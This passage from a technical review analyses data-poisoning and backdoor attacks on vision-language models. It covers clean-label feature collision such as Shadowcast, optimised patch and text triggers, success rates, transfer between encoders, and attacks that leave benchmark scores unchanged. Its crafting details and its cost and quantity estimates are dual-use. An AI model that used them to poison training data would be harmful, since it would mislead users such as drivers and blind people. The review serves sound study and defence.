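With 30 poisons, the success rate was above 60%. With more than 50, it passed 95% for the Trump-to-Biden attack and 80% for the engine-light attack. Each rate comes from 200 photographs, so the choice of photographs could shift a rate of 60% by about 7 percentage points either way and a rate of 95% by about 3, far too little to explain the effect. Xu and colleagues also poisoned MiniGPT-v2, another 7-billion-parameter VLM, using images crafted on that model and training for two passes over the data. Its success rate exceeded 50% at about 50 poisons.

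Xu and colleagues print answers from LLaVA-1.5 models trained with 100 poisons. The poisoned model gives the same answer for two different photographs of Trump, saying that each shows the current US president Joe Biden, dressed in a suit and tie. Biden was president when they wrote the poisoned texts, which give him that title, so the model learned the title along with the name. The suit and tie are correct, at least according to the clean model's description of the first photograph, and getting the rest of the sentence right makes the wrong name more believable.

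The engine light works in a similar way. One test photograph shows an orange light with the word "CHECK" on it. The clean model identifies it as a check engine light. The poisoned model gets the colour right but, despite the printed word, calls it a low fuel light and adds that the car needs refuelling soon.

Of the four tasks, making the model mistake an engine warning light for a fuel light seems the most likely to do harm. People who ask what a warning light means usually don't know, and they have no reason to doubt the answer. A driver given the wrong answer would fill the tank and keep driving with an engine fault. By contrast, most adults would recognise Donald Trump in a photograph and conclude that the model is wrong if it misidentified him.

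Xu and colleagues found that the clean and poisoned models scored about the same on two standard tests: VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday scenes. Tests of general ability can't contain many questions about Trump or engine lights, so a developer who checked only those scores would release the poisoned model.

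Xu and colleagues also tried three other questions for each task, none of which the model had seen in fine-tuning, because an attack that worked for only one wording would reach few users. The attack remained effective. This fits with how the poisoned examples work, since they tie a concept to the features of an image, which are the same whatever the user asks.

### Healthy hamburgers

Success is harder to measure in a persuasion attack, because a search for the phrase "healthy food" would miss an answer that claims a hamburger is good for the body without using those words. Xu and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5-turbo each question and answer, without the image, and asked whether the exchange mentions that the food is healthy, or that the activity benefits physical health. They used the share of yes answers as the success rate.

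The attack reportedly works on both persuasion tasks. The reported figure of over 50% for MiniGPT-v2 with about 50 poison samples covers all four tasks.

The video game result has to be adjusted for a high baseline. LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described playing video games as good for physical health on about half of the test images. If a poisoned model did so on 90% of them, the poison would account for only about 40 percentage points. A rate just above 50% would be almost no evidence that the poisoning worked on a model with a similar baseline.

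Xu and colleagues take the 50% to mean that the model began neutral and the attack shifted its position, but a model that says yes to one picture and no to the next isn't neutral about video games. It may not have recognised the game in some of the pictures, or the yes-or-no format may have made a yes more likely. Either way, the task is a poor test of whether poisoning can make a model argue against what it would otherwise say. The hamburger task is a better test because the clean model's printed answers on hamburgers are firmly negative.

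The clean model calls a hamburger with fries unhealthy, citing its calories, fats and sodium. The poisoned model calls the same meal healthy and lists tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. The tomatoes and lettuce are plausible, but for another hamburger with fries, the poisoned model lists broccoli, which hamburgers rarely contain, and "a protein-rich meat, such as chicken or beef".

This answer mostly describes a different meal rather than arguing for hamburgers. The likely cause is the clean-label text, which has to match a photograph of vegetables and therefore describes vegetables. Training links that description, along with the praise, to the features of a hamburger. An attacker who wanted the model to defend actual hamburgers would need texts about hamburgers, and a reviewer would notice such a text next to a picture of salad. Matching the text to the image therefore hides the poison in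 the training data but makes the poisoned answers easier to recognise as false.

The poisoned model recognises the video game in only some of its answers. In one, it describes a girl playing with a toy, "such as a toy car", and praises the exercise she is getting. In another, it recognises that the child is playing a video game but still calls this good for physical health, because games can improve reflexes and hand-eye coordination. The clean model answered no to the same picture. The poisoned model's second answer comes closest of the printed examples to persuasion in the ordinary sense, because it describes the scene correctly and then draws the attacker's conclusion from it.

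A sighted user can compare the description with the plate, but someone who relies on the assistant because they can't see the food can't check whether it has invented a side of broccoli. Xu and colleagues call their health tasks healthcare misinformation, which is a loose description of tasks about hamburgers and video games. None of the four tasks involves a medical image, where the user usually couldn't check the answer either.

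### What the human raters judged

Xu and colleagues recruited 11 people to rate answers to the two persuasion tasks. The answers came from three versions of LLaVA-1.5: the clean model, one trained with 50 poisons and one trained with 100. For each model and task, three raters each judged a different set of 30 answers, for a total of 270 answers per task and 18 surveys. Some people therefore completed more than one survey. Each survey took 25 to 30 minutes.

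The raters decided whether each answer agreed with the destination concept and rated its coherence and its relevance to the image, each from 1 to 5.

On the first of these, the raters and GPT-3.5-turbo agreed in 99% of cases, or all but about three of 270. This is good evidence that the success rates measure what they are meant to measure. The task was also easy, since the raters and the model only had to read a short text and say whether it called the food healthy.

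Raters found the poisoned models' answers about as coherent as the clean model's. Relevance ratings were also similar, apart from a small drop for the hamburgers, as expected if the model keeps mentioning vegetables that aren't there. For several reasons, the survey can't support the conclusion Xu and colleagues draw from these ratings, that the poisoned answers subtly mislead users.

The raters had read in the survey's title that they were evaluating poisoned models, and in its introduction that the study was about data poisoning, so they could not be fooled.

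The instructions also told raters to ignore whether an answer was right about the destination concept. For example, an answer that calls junk food healthy because it contains cucumber should get a high relevance rating if there is cucumber in the picture. This is a sensible way to measure relevance alone, but it doesn't measure whether readers accept the claim, which is what a persuasion study would need to test.

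Before they began, the raters had to study a worked example. Its recommended coherence rating is 5 for a detailed answer that calls a meal of sandwich, fruit and nuts healthy, on the grounds that the reasoning is convincing. A short answer that hamburgers are not healthy food gets a 3 because no explanation follows. A longer negative answer gets a 5, so the scale favours elaborate answers rather than false claims as such. The poisoned texts taught the model to elaborate, which may partly explain the poisoned models' ratings.

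Finally, the three raters for each model worked on separate sets, so only one person rated each answer. The data therefore don't measure how much two people would agree about what counts as coherent.

The survey does establish that poisoning leaves the model fluent. This matters because garbled text about hamburgers would reveal the poisoning. To find out whether the answers change anyone's mind, researchers would have to show them to people who know nothing about the poisoning, ask what those people think of the food before and after, and compare them with a group who read the clean model's answers. The effect would probably depend on the subject. People already have opinions about hamburgers, and one odd answer from a chatbot seems unlikely to change them. The model has more room to influence what people believe about a food they have never eaten or a warning light they have never seen.

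### Later attacks without a trigger

Jian and Yang reuse Shadowcast's photographs of Trump and Biden in their attack on preference data, but produce the texts more simply. They collect 16 answers per photograph from the victim's starting checkpoint about who is pictured, and keep those that name exactly one of the two men. They build 1,195 candidate pairs from 277 photographs of Biden.

Jian and Yang's attack doesn't need a second model to rewrite the texts, because a direct question already produces the name. The texts come from the victim model itself, so a reviewer looking for contributions in an unusual style would not find any.

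In the traffic light task, where the poisoned model calls red lights green, the developer again could not detect the poisoning from the general scores. With a poison rate of 5%, Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest Qwen model tested, scored 37.6% on VizWiz and 57.3% on GQA, compared with 37.9% and 57.6% without poison. In the Trump task, the success rate varied by up to 8.5 percentage points across three phrasings of the question.

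A larger model was not reliably safer. Qwen3-VL-2B was easier to attack than the 8-billion-parameter version in the traffic light task but harder to attack in the car task. Jian and Yang don't explain the difference.

Their clean data have the same weakness as those of Xu and colleagues, which is that they barely cover the poisoned subjects. Of the 12,283 clean preference pairs, 7,111 are yes-or-no questions about whether some object is in the picture, and the other 5,172 are descriptions. Neither kind teaches the model much about who Trump is or what colour a car is, and Jian and Yang removed any picture that appeared in both the clean data and the car and traffic light sets. Removing the overlap makes the test fairer, but it also means that most of the training examples on these subjects were poisoned. Both experiments therefore most closely resemble the case of a developer who fine-tunes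 on a small, general dataset and accepts outside contributions on a topic that the rest of the data hardly covers.

An attacker who wants to influence shopping or voting may not need to poison training data. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), the attacker alters an image that enters the conversation, and the model behaves normally until the user asks about a topic the attacker has chosen, such as politics or which phone, car or stock to buy. The image affects only the conversations that contain it, whereas a poisoned model gives its false answer to everyone who asks about the subject.

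## Whether poisoned images work on other models, concepts and datasets

Shadowcast achieved success rates of 80% to 95% under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker had the victim's own vision encoder, the two concepts in each pair were similar, and the training set contained only 3,500 clean examples. When researchers changed these conditions, the success rate usually fell, in one case to zero.

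### Why a change made for one encoder can affect another

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder has to make the images on a surrogate. The made-up feature from earlier, a weighted sum of pixel values that the attacker's perturbation moved by about 10.6, shows why this can work. Suppose a second encoder has a feature of the same form with its own mix of positive and negative weights. Wherever the two weights have the same sign, the perturbation pushes the second feature in the intended direction, and wherever they differ, it pushes the other way. If the signs agree for a share $a$ of the pixel values, the second feature moves by

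$$(2a - 1) \times 10.6$$

For unrelated encoders, $a$ is about 0.5 and the pushes cancel. If the encoders agree on 60% of the signs, the feature moves by 2.1. This is a fifth of the original effect, but more than 100 times the typical effect of random noise of the same strength. A poisoned image can therefore affect another encoder even if the two agree only somewhat more often than chance.

Networks trained on similar images for a similar purpose tend to respond to images more alike than chance would predict. For example, the CLIP-type encoders in many VLMs must all detect much the same visual details to match web images with their captions.

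Feature collision, however, requires the second encoder to give the altered lemon image features like a lime's. Most changes to a lemon's features don't do this, so a perturbation can change the second encoder's output without teaching the language model anything about limes.

Transfer should be weakest when the victim's encoder learned from very different images, such as medical scans, or takes images at another size, so that resizing blurs the perturbation. It should also be weaker if the language model receives features from layers the attacker didn't match, as in Qwen3-VL. Long optimisation can reduce transfer further, because 2,000 steps may fit the perturbation to quirks that only the surrogate has. Randomly resizing and cropping the image while crafting it can help, because this favours changes that don't depend on the exact position of each pixel.

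### Shadowcast without the victim's encoder

Xu and colleagues made poisoned images using InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 as surrogate models, then added the images to the fine-tuning data of LLaVA-1.5. The three models differ in their encoders, connectors and language model weights. The attack became weaker overall but generally still worked, as one would expect if the models' features match only partly. The paper reports the success rates only as curves, which rise consistently with the poison rate in seven of the eight combinations of task and surrogate.

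The exception is the hamburger task with MiniGPT-v2 as the surrogate, which Xu and colleagues don't explain. The same task behaved normally with InstructBLIP as the surrogate, so the cause can't be the task or LLaVA-1.5 alone. It could be the difference between the surrogates' encoders. It could also be the random resizing and cropping that Xu and colleagues applied when they crafted images on InstructBLIP, because InstructBLIP trains that way, but not when they used MiniGPT-v2.

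Poisoned images made with MiniGPT-v2 did work on LLaVA-1.5 in other cases. Xu and colleagues open their paper with answers from a LLaVA-1.5 model poisoned with such images, one from a label attack and one from a persuasion attack. These examples show that the attacks can transfer between models, but not how often they do.

The researchers attribute the transfer to the known tendency of adversarial images to fool more than one vision model. Their choice of models probably helped, because both surrogates use encoders from the EVA family, which were pretrained in part to reproduce the features of a CLIP network, and LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP. The experiment therefore tests transfer between related encoders. The texts also began as captions from LLaVA-1.5, the target model, although GPT-3.5-turbo's rewriting probably removed most of any advantage this gave.

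More recent attacks also transfer. The CBV poisons that Guo and colleagues made with CLIP alone worked about equally well on all four VLMs they tested. Jian and Yang report that their poisoned preference data transfer between models too, although their main results don't show this because the attacker crafts the images on the same checkpoint that the victim then trains. Transfer is more surprising for their method than for feature collision, because it tailors the pixels to one model's weights, and other models have different weights, often a different number of them. If the images still work, they presumably contain visual features that several encoders represent similarly.

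### Two re-runs with very different results

Two other groups ran Shadowcast as a baseline for their own work. Neither reproduced the original experiment, and both changed several things at once.

| | Xu and colleagues | *BackdoorVLM* | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Trump → Biden and three other similar pairs | car → banana | people → dogs |
| Clean data | 3,500 image descriptions | 20,000 captions, questions and dialogues | MSCOCO captions or VQA v2 questions |
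| Poison rate | up to 5.7% (200 poisons) | about 1% (200 poisons) | 5% |
| Crafting | 2,000 steps, ε = 8/255 | 1,000 steps, ε = 8/255 | 300 steps, "perturbation rate" 0.1 |
| What counts as success (label attacks) | answer names the destination and not the original | "banana" in place of "car" | "dog" appears in the answer |
| Success rate | over 95% for Trump → Biden with more than 50 poisons | 0.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56–58% on captioning, 63–66% on question answering |

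*BackdoorVLM* attributes its result of zero to the choice of concepts. It says Shadowcast swaps concepts within similar domains and doesn't carry over to a pair as unlike as a car and a banana. The results in the table do fall as the concepts become less alike. The explanation is also plausible because a photograph of a banana probably needs a larger shift in its features to resemble a car than one politician's photograph needs to resemble another's, so the same perturbation budget would leave the banana further from its target.

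Other results suggest that the distance between concepts matters less. With CBV, Guo and colleagues got cars described as jellyfish in 84% of captions and broccoli as motorcycles in 86%. Matching features can therefore link unrelated concepts, at least when a diffusion model can redraw part of the image and change pixels by more than 8 levels. Feature collision can also fail on similar concepts, as it mostly did with Trump and Biden in Jian and Yang's preference training.

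The amount of poison can't explain the zero result. *BackdoorVLM* used 200 poisons, the most tested in the original experiment, at a rate where the original label attacks succeeded more than half the time. Based on the original results, either the number or the rate should have been enough to produce a clear effect.

The training method also can't explain much of the gap between 95% and zero. *BackdoorVLM* used two passes that updated all the weights of the language model and connector, instead of one pass with LoRA. When *BackdoorVLM* compared these methods using a patch trigger at a 5% poison rate, concept substitution succeeded 65% of the time with full training and 82% with LoRA, a difference of only 17 percentage points.

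The clean data are a more likely explanation. Most of the attacks in *BackdoorVLM* use a trigger, and the benchmark adds correctly labelled pictures of cars so that the model learns to say "banana" only when the trigger is present. *BackdoorVLM* doesn't specify whether the Shadowcast run included these pictures, but if it did, they worked directly against the attack, which is meant to work on every picture of a car. Even without them, the model probably saw many correctly described cars, because the 20,000 clean examples draw on everyday photographs in which cars are common. Xu and colleagues' clean data probably did little to counteract the attack.

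The crafting of the images may also have gone wrong. *BackdoorVLM* describes matching images "in the embedding space" without naming the encoder or the layer. If it matched the single vector that CLIP uses to summarise an image, the 576 vectors that LLaVA-1.5 passes to its language model could still have differed. The optimiser also changed pixel values by a whole level at each step, five to ten times as much as in the original, which could have made a close match harder to reach.

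Scoring probably matters less, but it doesn't favour Shadowcast. In the benchmark's example of success, the model says that a banana is stopped at a traffic light, which is a sentence about traffic with one word replaced. If an attack trains the model on sentences like this, the model can learn the replacement directly. Shadowcast's clean-label texts describe real photographs of bananas, so a model poisoned with them is more likely to describe fruit than to insert "banana" into a sentence about traffic.

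Guo and colleagues' scores of 56% to 66% are easier to reconcile with the original. Their rule for success is looser, because a caption about a man walking his dog counts whether or not the model is poisoned. They don't report how often the clean model mentions dogs when captioning the same pictures, but the correction is probably small because most photographs of people don't contain a dog. They also define success for images that carry a trigger, which Shadowcast doesn't use, so it is unclear which images they tested it on.

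The scores vary surprisingly little across the four VLMs, by only 1.9 percentage points on captioning and 2.5 on question answering, although the models have different encoders. If Guo and colleagues crafted the images on CLIP, as they did for CBV, one would expect a clear advantage on LLaVA-1.5. Their "perturbation rate" of 0.1 might explain why there isn't one if it is a looser limit on pixel changes, because a looser limit would allow more changes that affect every encoder. It might also explain why ordinary question-answering accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points in this re-run, whereas Xu and colleagues found almost no loss.

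Training on Trump and Biden with *BackdoorVLM*'s 20,000 examples, or on cars and bananas with Xu and colleagues' 3,500, would help distinguish between these explanations. The re-runs so far show that Shadowcast's success rates depend heavily on the setup, but not that it fails whenever the concepts are far apart.

### Fifty examples or 1.4 per cent

All these experiments used training sets much smaller than those of most released models. To match the 1.4% rate of Xu and colleagues' 50 poisons in LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples, an attacker would need

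$$665{,}000 \times \frac{50}{3{,}500} = 9{,}500$$

poisoned images. At 86 seconds each, they would take about 227 hours on one graphics card, or a day on ten. Guo and colleagues timed Shadowcast at 205 seconds per image, which would raise the total to 542 hours. Either is affordable for a determined attacker. Getting 9,500 examples on one subject into someone else's dataset unnoticed is much harder. With only 200 source photographs, as in the original experiment, each would have to appear about 48 times with different perturbations, and a search for near-duplicates would find them.

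If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images and not on their share of the training data, the attacker needs only 50 images and 72 minutes. Whether the number or the share matters is an empirical question, but theory helps to show what the answer depends on.

Jian and Yang derive a condition for preference tuning in terms of the rate. Let $\rho$ be the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of clean ones. Let $\bar\psi_p$ and $\bar\psi_c$ be the average pushes that a poisoned and a clean pair give the model towards the attacker's answer at the start of training. For a fixed number of training steps, the preference on the attacker's target images is certain to flip, on average, if $\bar\psi_p$ is above a threshold $\kappa$ and

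$$\rho > \frac{\kappa - \bar\psi_c}{\bar\psi_p - \kappa}$$

The threshold rises with how strongly the model initially prefers the correct answer. The result assumes that gradients change smoothly and that training uses plain gradient descent. The formula includes the ratio but not the dataset's size.

But developers usually pass over the whole dataset a set number of times, so a larger dataset means more steps. With $K$ poisoned and $N$ clean examples, one pass gives a total push of roughly

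$$K\bar\psi_p + N\bar\psi_c$$

if the pushes stay the same throughout training. When the clean examples have nothing to do with the attacker's subject, $\bar\psi_c$ is about zero and only the number of poisons counts. When they contradict the attacker, $\bar\psi_c$ is negative, and the number of poisons has to grow with the dataset.

Suppose each poisoned lemon image pushes the model one unit towards calling limes lemons, and each correctly labelled lime image pushes it one unit back. If one clean example in 1,000 shows a lime, a set of 3,500 contains about 3.5 limes, which 50 poisoned images easily outweigh. A set of 665,000 contains 665 limes, which outweigh the poisoned images. If neither set contains any limes, nothing counteracts the poisoned images in either. A real model would be less clear-cut, because training on unrelated pictures also changes the weights and can erode what the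 model learned from the poisoned images. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of clean examples of the chosen subject matters more to an attacker than the size of the dataset, so an obscure warning light would be an easier target than a car.

The published tests of Shadowcast and CBV can't separate the effect of the number of poisons from the effect of their rate. Xu and colleagues added poisons without changing the amount of clean data, so the number and the rate rose together. Guo and colleagues' tests of different poison rates have the same limitation. *BackdoorVLM* found that a patch trigger at a fixed rate of about 1% worked better after several passes over the data than after one. The number and rate of poisons stayed the same, so how many times the model trains on each poison also matters. A direct test would keep the number of poisons at 50 and add increasing amounts of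 clean data, once with pictures of the attacked subject and once without.

### When users' pictures look different from the training pictures

A poison also has to work on users' images, which may not resemble the attacker's. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for backdoors in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*. They assume that the attacker builds a poisoned instruction set without knowing what kind of data users will submit.

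To create a controlled mismatch, they used Stable Diffusion to redraw the training images in styles such as Expressionism and Realism, and used language models to lengthen or shorten the questions and answers. They then added triggers meant to make the model answer "banana", fine-tuned OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, on the altered data, and tested it on ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr30K.

The ten older attacks tested included BadNets, which pastes a patch into the image, and Blended, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on ordinary photographs after the model was trained on redrawn ones.

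| Training images | Trigger | ASR on COCO | ASR on Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressionism | BadNets patch | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Expressionism | Blended picture | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Realism | BadNets patch | 14.3% | 22.5% |
| Realism | Blended picture | 98.4% | 96.9% |

When the images were not redrawn, every image trigger succeeded more than 76% of the time at a 10% poison rate. Moving from COCO to Flickr30K made little difference, apparently because both are collections of ordinary photographs and are similar enough for a trigger to carry over. A change of style is a harder test, which the patch fails.

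Liang and colleagues measure the loss with a score they call ASR-G, which is the success rate with the mismatch divided by the rate without it, capped at 1. When the model was trained on Expressionist images and tested on COCO, the patch scored 0.08 and Blended scored 0.99. The researchers conclude that a trigger generalises better if its pattern is distinctive and doesn't depend on a particular kind of data or model. It also has to compete with the rest of the image for influence over the answer. Similarly, when the questions changed, text triggers made of unusual characters kept working, but one that consisted of a writing style became less effective.

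Their own attack, MABA, is based on both conclusions. It uses an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output, to find the most influential image regions and words. It then places simple triggers there, using patches of colour in the image and symbols in the text. Liang and colleagues report that MABA raised ASR-G by 36.4% and succeeded more than 97% of the time at a poison rate of 0.2%, even with a large mismatch between training and test data. They tested it on OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and Otter.

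*BackdoorVLM* ran a simplified version of MABA on newer models, without a mismatch in style. On the car-to-banana task, where Shadowcast scored zero, the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 50.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Most of this success came from the text. With only the image trigger present, the rates were 8.3% and 3.6%.

Attacks without a trigger have had no comparable test. Xu and colleagues took their test photographs from the same image searches as the photographs they used to craft the poisoned images. News pictures of Trump probably look much the same wherever they come from, but a driver's photograph of a dashboard at night could look quite different from the pictures of warning lights that an image search returns. The experiment doesn't show whether the poisoned model would still misread such a photograph.

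## How image patches and text phrases become triggers

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to the image, the instruction or both in some ordinary training examples, and replaces each response with the one the trigger should produce. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual. Shadowcast, by contrast, changes what a model says about ordinary photographs without a trigger.

### How fine-tuning links a trigger to a response

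Write $I_\tau$ and $x_\tau$ for the image and instruction of an example that contains the trigger, and $y^*$ for the attacker's response. With the trigger written in, the two-part loss from earlier becomes

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(I, x, y) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell_b(I_\tau, x_\tau, y^*)$$

If the model doesn't respond to the blue square on the 20 poisoned photographs in the grocer's dataset, it can lower the loss on them only by making "free" more likely for every photograph, which raises the loss on the other 980. The square is the only thing that the 20 share and the 980 lack, so training can lower the loss on both groups at once through weights that respond to it.

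*ProjLens* (2026) found signs of both effects in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its experiment trained only the connector, with 10 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, so that the model would give a fixed refusal whenever noise covered the image. The model then refused 91.8% of the noisy images and almost none of the clean ones. But the refusal's normalised probability also rose on clean images, from 13% to 51%, compared with 97% on noisy images.

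The paper traces this to a simple change in the connector. If $f$ is the feature vector that enters a layer, the dominant part of what training adds to the layer's output has roughly the form

$$\sigma \, (f \cdot u) \, v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are fixed vectors and $\sigma$ is a number. Every image therefore moves in the same direction, $v$, which leads towards the refusal. How far it moves depends on $f \cdot u$, and the trigger works by changing that product. A low-rank part of the weight change, meaning one built from a few such terms, was enough to reproduce the backdoor with a success rate of 89.1%.

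A data-level attacker chooses only the trigger, the response and the number of examples. A training-level attacker can also raise $\lambda$ or add losses that no set of examples could impose. BadToken, for example, penalises the poisoned model for drifting from a clean copy of the encoder and connector. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model poisoned with TrojVLM, another training-level attack, attends both to the trigger in the corner of the image and to the parts it needs to answer the question.

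### Making a patch stand out to a frozen encoder

The model can learn a trigger only if it can tell triggered images from clean ones. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), several of whom later built MABA, argue in *VL-Trojan* that ordinary patches make this difficult when the vision encoder is frozen. A small patch hardly changes the features, so training pushes the model to give two different answers to nearly the same input. A frozen encoder can't learn to separate the two kinds of image, as a trainable one could.

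The simplified model used earlier for feature collision shows how much this matters. Suppose the trigger shifts an image's features by $d$. A training step on the triggered image adds $c\,(F(I) + d)$ to the weights for the attacker's answer, and a step on the clean image subtracts $c\,F(I)$. The net change is $c\,d$, so the gap between the two images' scores grows by

$$c \, \lVert d \rVert^2$$

A trigger that shifts the features one tenth as far as another needs a hundred times as many training steps to produce the same gap. The model can therefore still learn a patch that barely changes the encoder's features, but it will do so slowly.

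VL-Trojan optimises the patch to make $d$ large. A small network generates the patch, and the attacker trains that network to minimise a weighted sum of two terms, each averaged over the images to be poisoned:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \cos\big(F(I_\tau), F(I)\big) + \cos\big(F(I_\tau), G(y)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\cos\big(F(I_\tau), F(I'_\tau)\big)$$

Here $F$ and $G$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $I'$ is another image from the same batch. The first term pushes the features of a triggered image away from those of the clean image and its correct text. The second pulls the features of triggered images together, so that they form a compact group with a common response.

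The attacker pairs the patch with a short text trigger. A search builds the text trigger one character at a time, keeping the strings that move the instruction's features furthest from their clean values.

Liang and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo, which keeps both its CLIP encoder and its language model frozen and trains only the layers that connect them. They poisoned 116 examples, or 0.5% of a set of image descriptions, to make the model say "banana", and trained it for three passes over the data. On COCO photographs the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an ordinary patch and 30.7% for a second picture blended over the image. The attack did not change the captioning score on clean images. The backdoor also carried over between tasks, succeeding more than 99% of the time when the training examples asked for the differences between two images and the test asked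 for a caption.

At a poison rate of 0.25%, about 58 examples, Liang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Trigger | ASR on COCO |
|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0.7% |
| Patch optimised to cluster triggered images ($\mathcal{L}_2$) | 16.6% |
| Patch optimised to leave the clean features ($\mathcal{L}_1$) | 89.0% |
| Patch optimised for both | 96.7% |
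| Text trigger alone | 1.0% |
| Fully optimised patch and text trigger | 97.9% |

This is good evidence for their diagnosis. The optimised patches come from the same generator and differ only in the attacker's objective, and moving the features away from the clean ones accounted for most of the effect.

The optimised patch's effectiveness depends on the encoder used to make it. When the attacker made it on a different CLIP network, the image trigger alone succeeded 1.1% of the time with one surrogate, 0.7% with another and 64.6% with a third. Adding the text trigger raised all three rates to at least 97.7%. With the two weakest surrogates, the text must have caused nearly all the successes, although text alone had failed with 58 examples. The text trigger apparently went from useless to almost perfect somewhere between 58 and 116 examples. Comparing triggers at a single poison rate can miss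 such a jump.

### Twelve attacks under the same conditions

*BackdoorVLM* compares three attacks with text triggers, five that work through images and four with two-part triggers. It fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 20,000 clean examples plus 200 poisoned ones, equal to 1% of the clean examples. It trained the connector and the full language model for two passes and kept the encoder frozen. The attacks had up to five goals, including making the model give a fixed refusal and making it replace cars with bananas.

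One text trigger is a made-up word at a random place in the instruction, and another is a short sentence about having watched a film. The image triggers include a patch of noise 30 pixels wide at a random position, a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image at 20% strength, and SIG, a faint wave pattern across the whole image. The table gives success rates with the trigger present.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, refusal | LLaVA-1.5, car → banana | Qwen2.5-VL, refusal | Qwen2.5-VL, car → banana |
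|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 100.0% | 73.0% | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Sentence | 100.0% | 53.1% | 100.0% | 18.2% |
| Noise patch | 0.0% | 17.1% | 5.2% | 19.9% |
| Waves (SIG) | 0.0% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 23.4% |
| Blended picture | 97.3% | 70.2% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| Made-up word and noise patch | 100.0% | 77.5% | 100.0% | 38.8% |

Text triggers scored above 97% on every goal except the banana one. No model refused when the trigger was absent. Models trained with the noise patch also said "banana" without it, 11.2% of the time for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. After subtracting these rates, the patch accounts for only 6 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 12 in Qwen2.5-VL.

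The two-part triggers worked mostly through their text. Every poisoned example contained both halves, but when *BackdoorVLM* tested them separately on LLaVA-1.5, the made-up word alone produced the refusal 100% of the time and the patch alone never did. VL-Trojan's trigger gave the same result, even though its patch was optimised. The image half contributed more when the goal concerned the image's content. Dual-Key combines the word "Consider" with an optimised patch, and on the banana task it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the word alone, 9.7% with the patch alone and 36.4% with both.

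### Do models favour text?

*BackdoorVLM* attributes these results to VLMs giving more weight to textual instructions than to visual evidence. The training loss may be another reason for the two-part results. Once the made-up word alone gives the next token of the refusal a probability of 0.99, that token adds only 0.01 to the loss. Learning the patch could then reduce the loss very little, whether or not the model was capable of learning it.

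Another experiment in the benchmark supports this account. For every poisoned example, it added one copy with only the text trigger and one with only the image trigger, both with ordinary responses. The word alone no longer reliably predicted the attacker's response, so the model had to use the patch as well. With VL-Trojan's trigger, LLaVA-1.5 did so, refusing 98.8% of the time when both halves were present and 9.3% when only the text half was. The dominance of text had largely disappeared for this trigger, although *BackdoorVLM* describes it as persisting in this experiment.

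With the plain noise patch, LLaVA-1.5 didn't learn to use the image half of the trigger. It refused 81.7% of the time with both halves and 79.1% with the word alone. With the same trigger, Qwen2.5-VL refused 93.6% of the time with both halves and 9.8% with the word alone. Whether a model can use the image half thus depends on the patch and the model, and a general preference for text doesn't explain the difference.

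Text triggers aren't always more effective than image triggers, either. In *VL-Trojan*'s test with 58 poisoned examples, the optimised patch succeeded 96.7% of the time and the text trigger 1.0%. *VL-Trojan* kept OpenFlamingo's language model frozen, whereas *BackdoorVLM* trained the whole language model. A text trigger is probably easier to learn when the layers that process the text can change. The number of poisoned examples also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of freezing the language model.

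Another advantage of the made-up word is that it always enters the language model as the same few token vectors, and nothing in the clean data resembles them. The noise patch lands at a random position, so it lines up differently with the encoder's 14-pixel squares from image to image and shares some of those squares with its surroundings. The features it produces presumably vary a good deal.

Some evidence does point to a real disadvantage for image triggers. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, planted backdoors in InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to instructions. In one set of runs, each poisoned example had a trigger in either the image or the text, never both, so the model couldn't rely on the text trigger instead of learning the image one. They then divided the backdoor's effect between the two triggers by averaging what each added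 alone and in combination with the other. At a 5% poison rate, with a white box as the image trigger, text contributed 0.97 and the image 0.006. With a pair of eyeglasses as the image trigger, text contributed 0.74 and the image 0.12. InstructPix2Pix generates images and has a different structure from a VLM, so these results can't settle the question for VLMs.

After training, a text backdoor can also be activated through an image. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who has the model's weights and knows the trigger word can alter an image to do this while the user's question stays clean.

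### Are large patterns easier to learn?

*BackdoorVLM* attributes the blended picture's success to its size, because a pattern that covers a large area should be easier to associate with a response than a patch. If the attacker adds the 30-pixel patch to an image already at the input size of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the patch touches about 9 of the image's 576 squares, while the blended picture changes all of them. In heatmaps of two test photographs, the encoder's attention was concentrated on the patch but spread out over the blended picture, which fits this explanation. Recognising part of the picture may therefore be enough to activate the backdoor.

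But size alone doesn't explain how well a trigger works. The waves also cover the whole image, and they did no better than the patch at making LLaVA-1.5 refuse, which *BackdoorVLM* attributes to robustness against frequency patterns. The blended picture's success rate fell from 97.3% on LLaVA-1.5 to 64.3% on Qwen2.5-VL with no change in its size.

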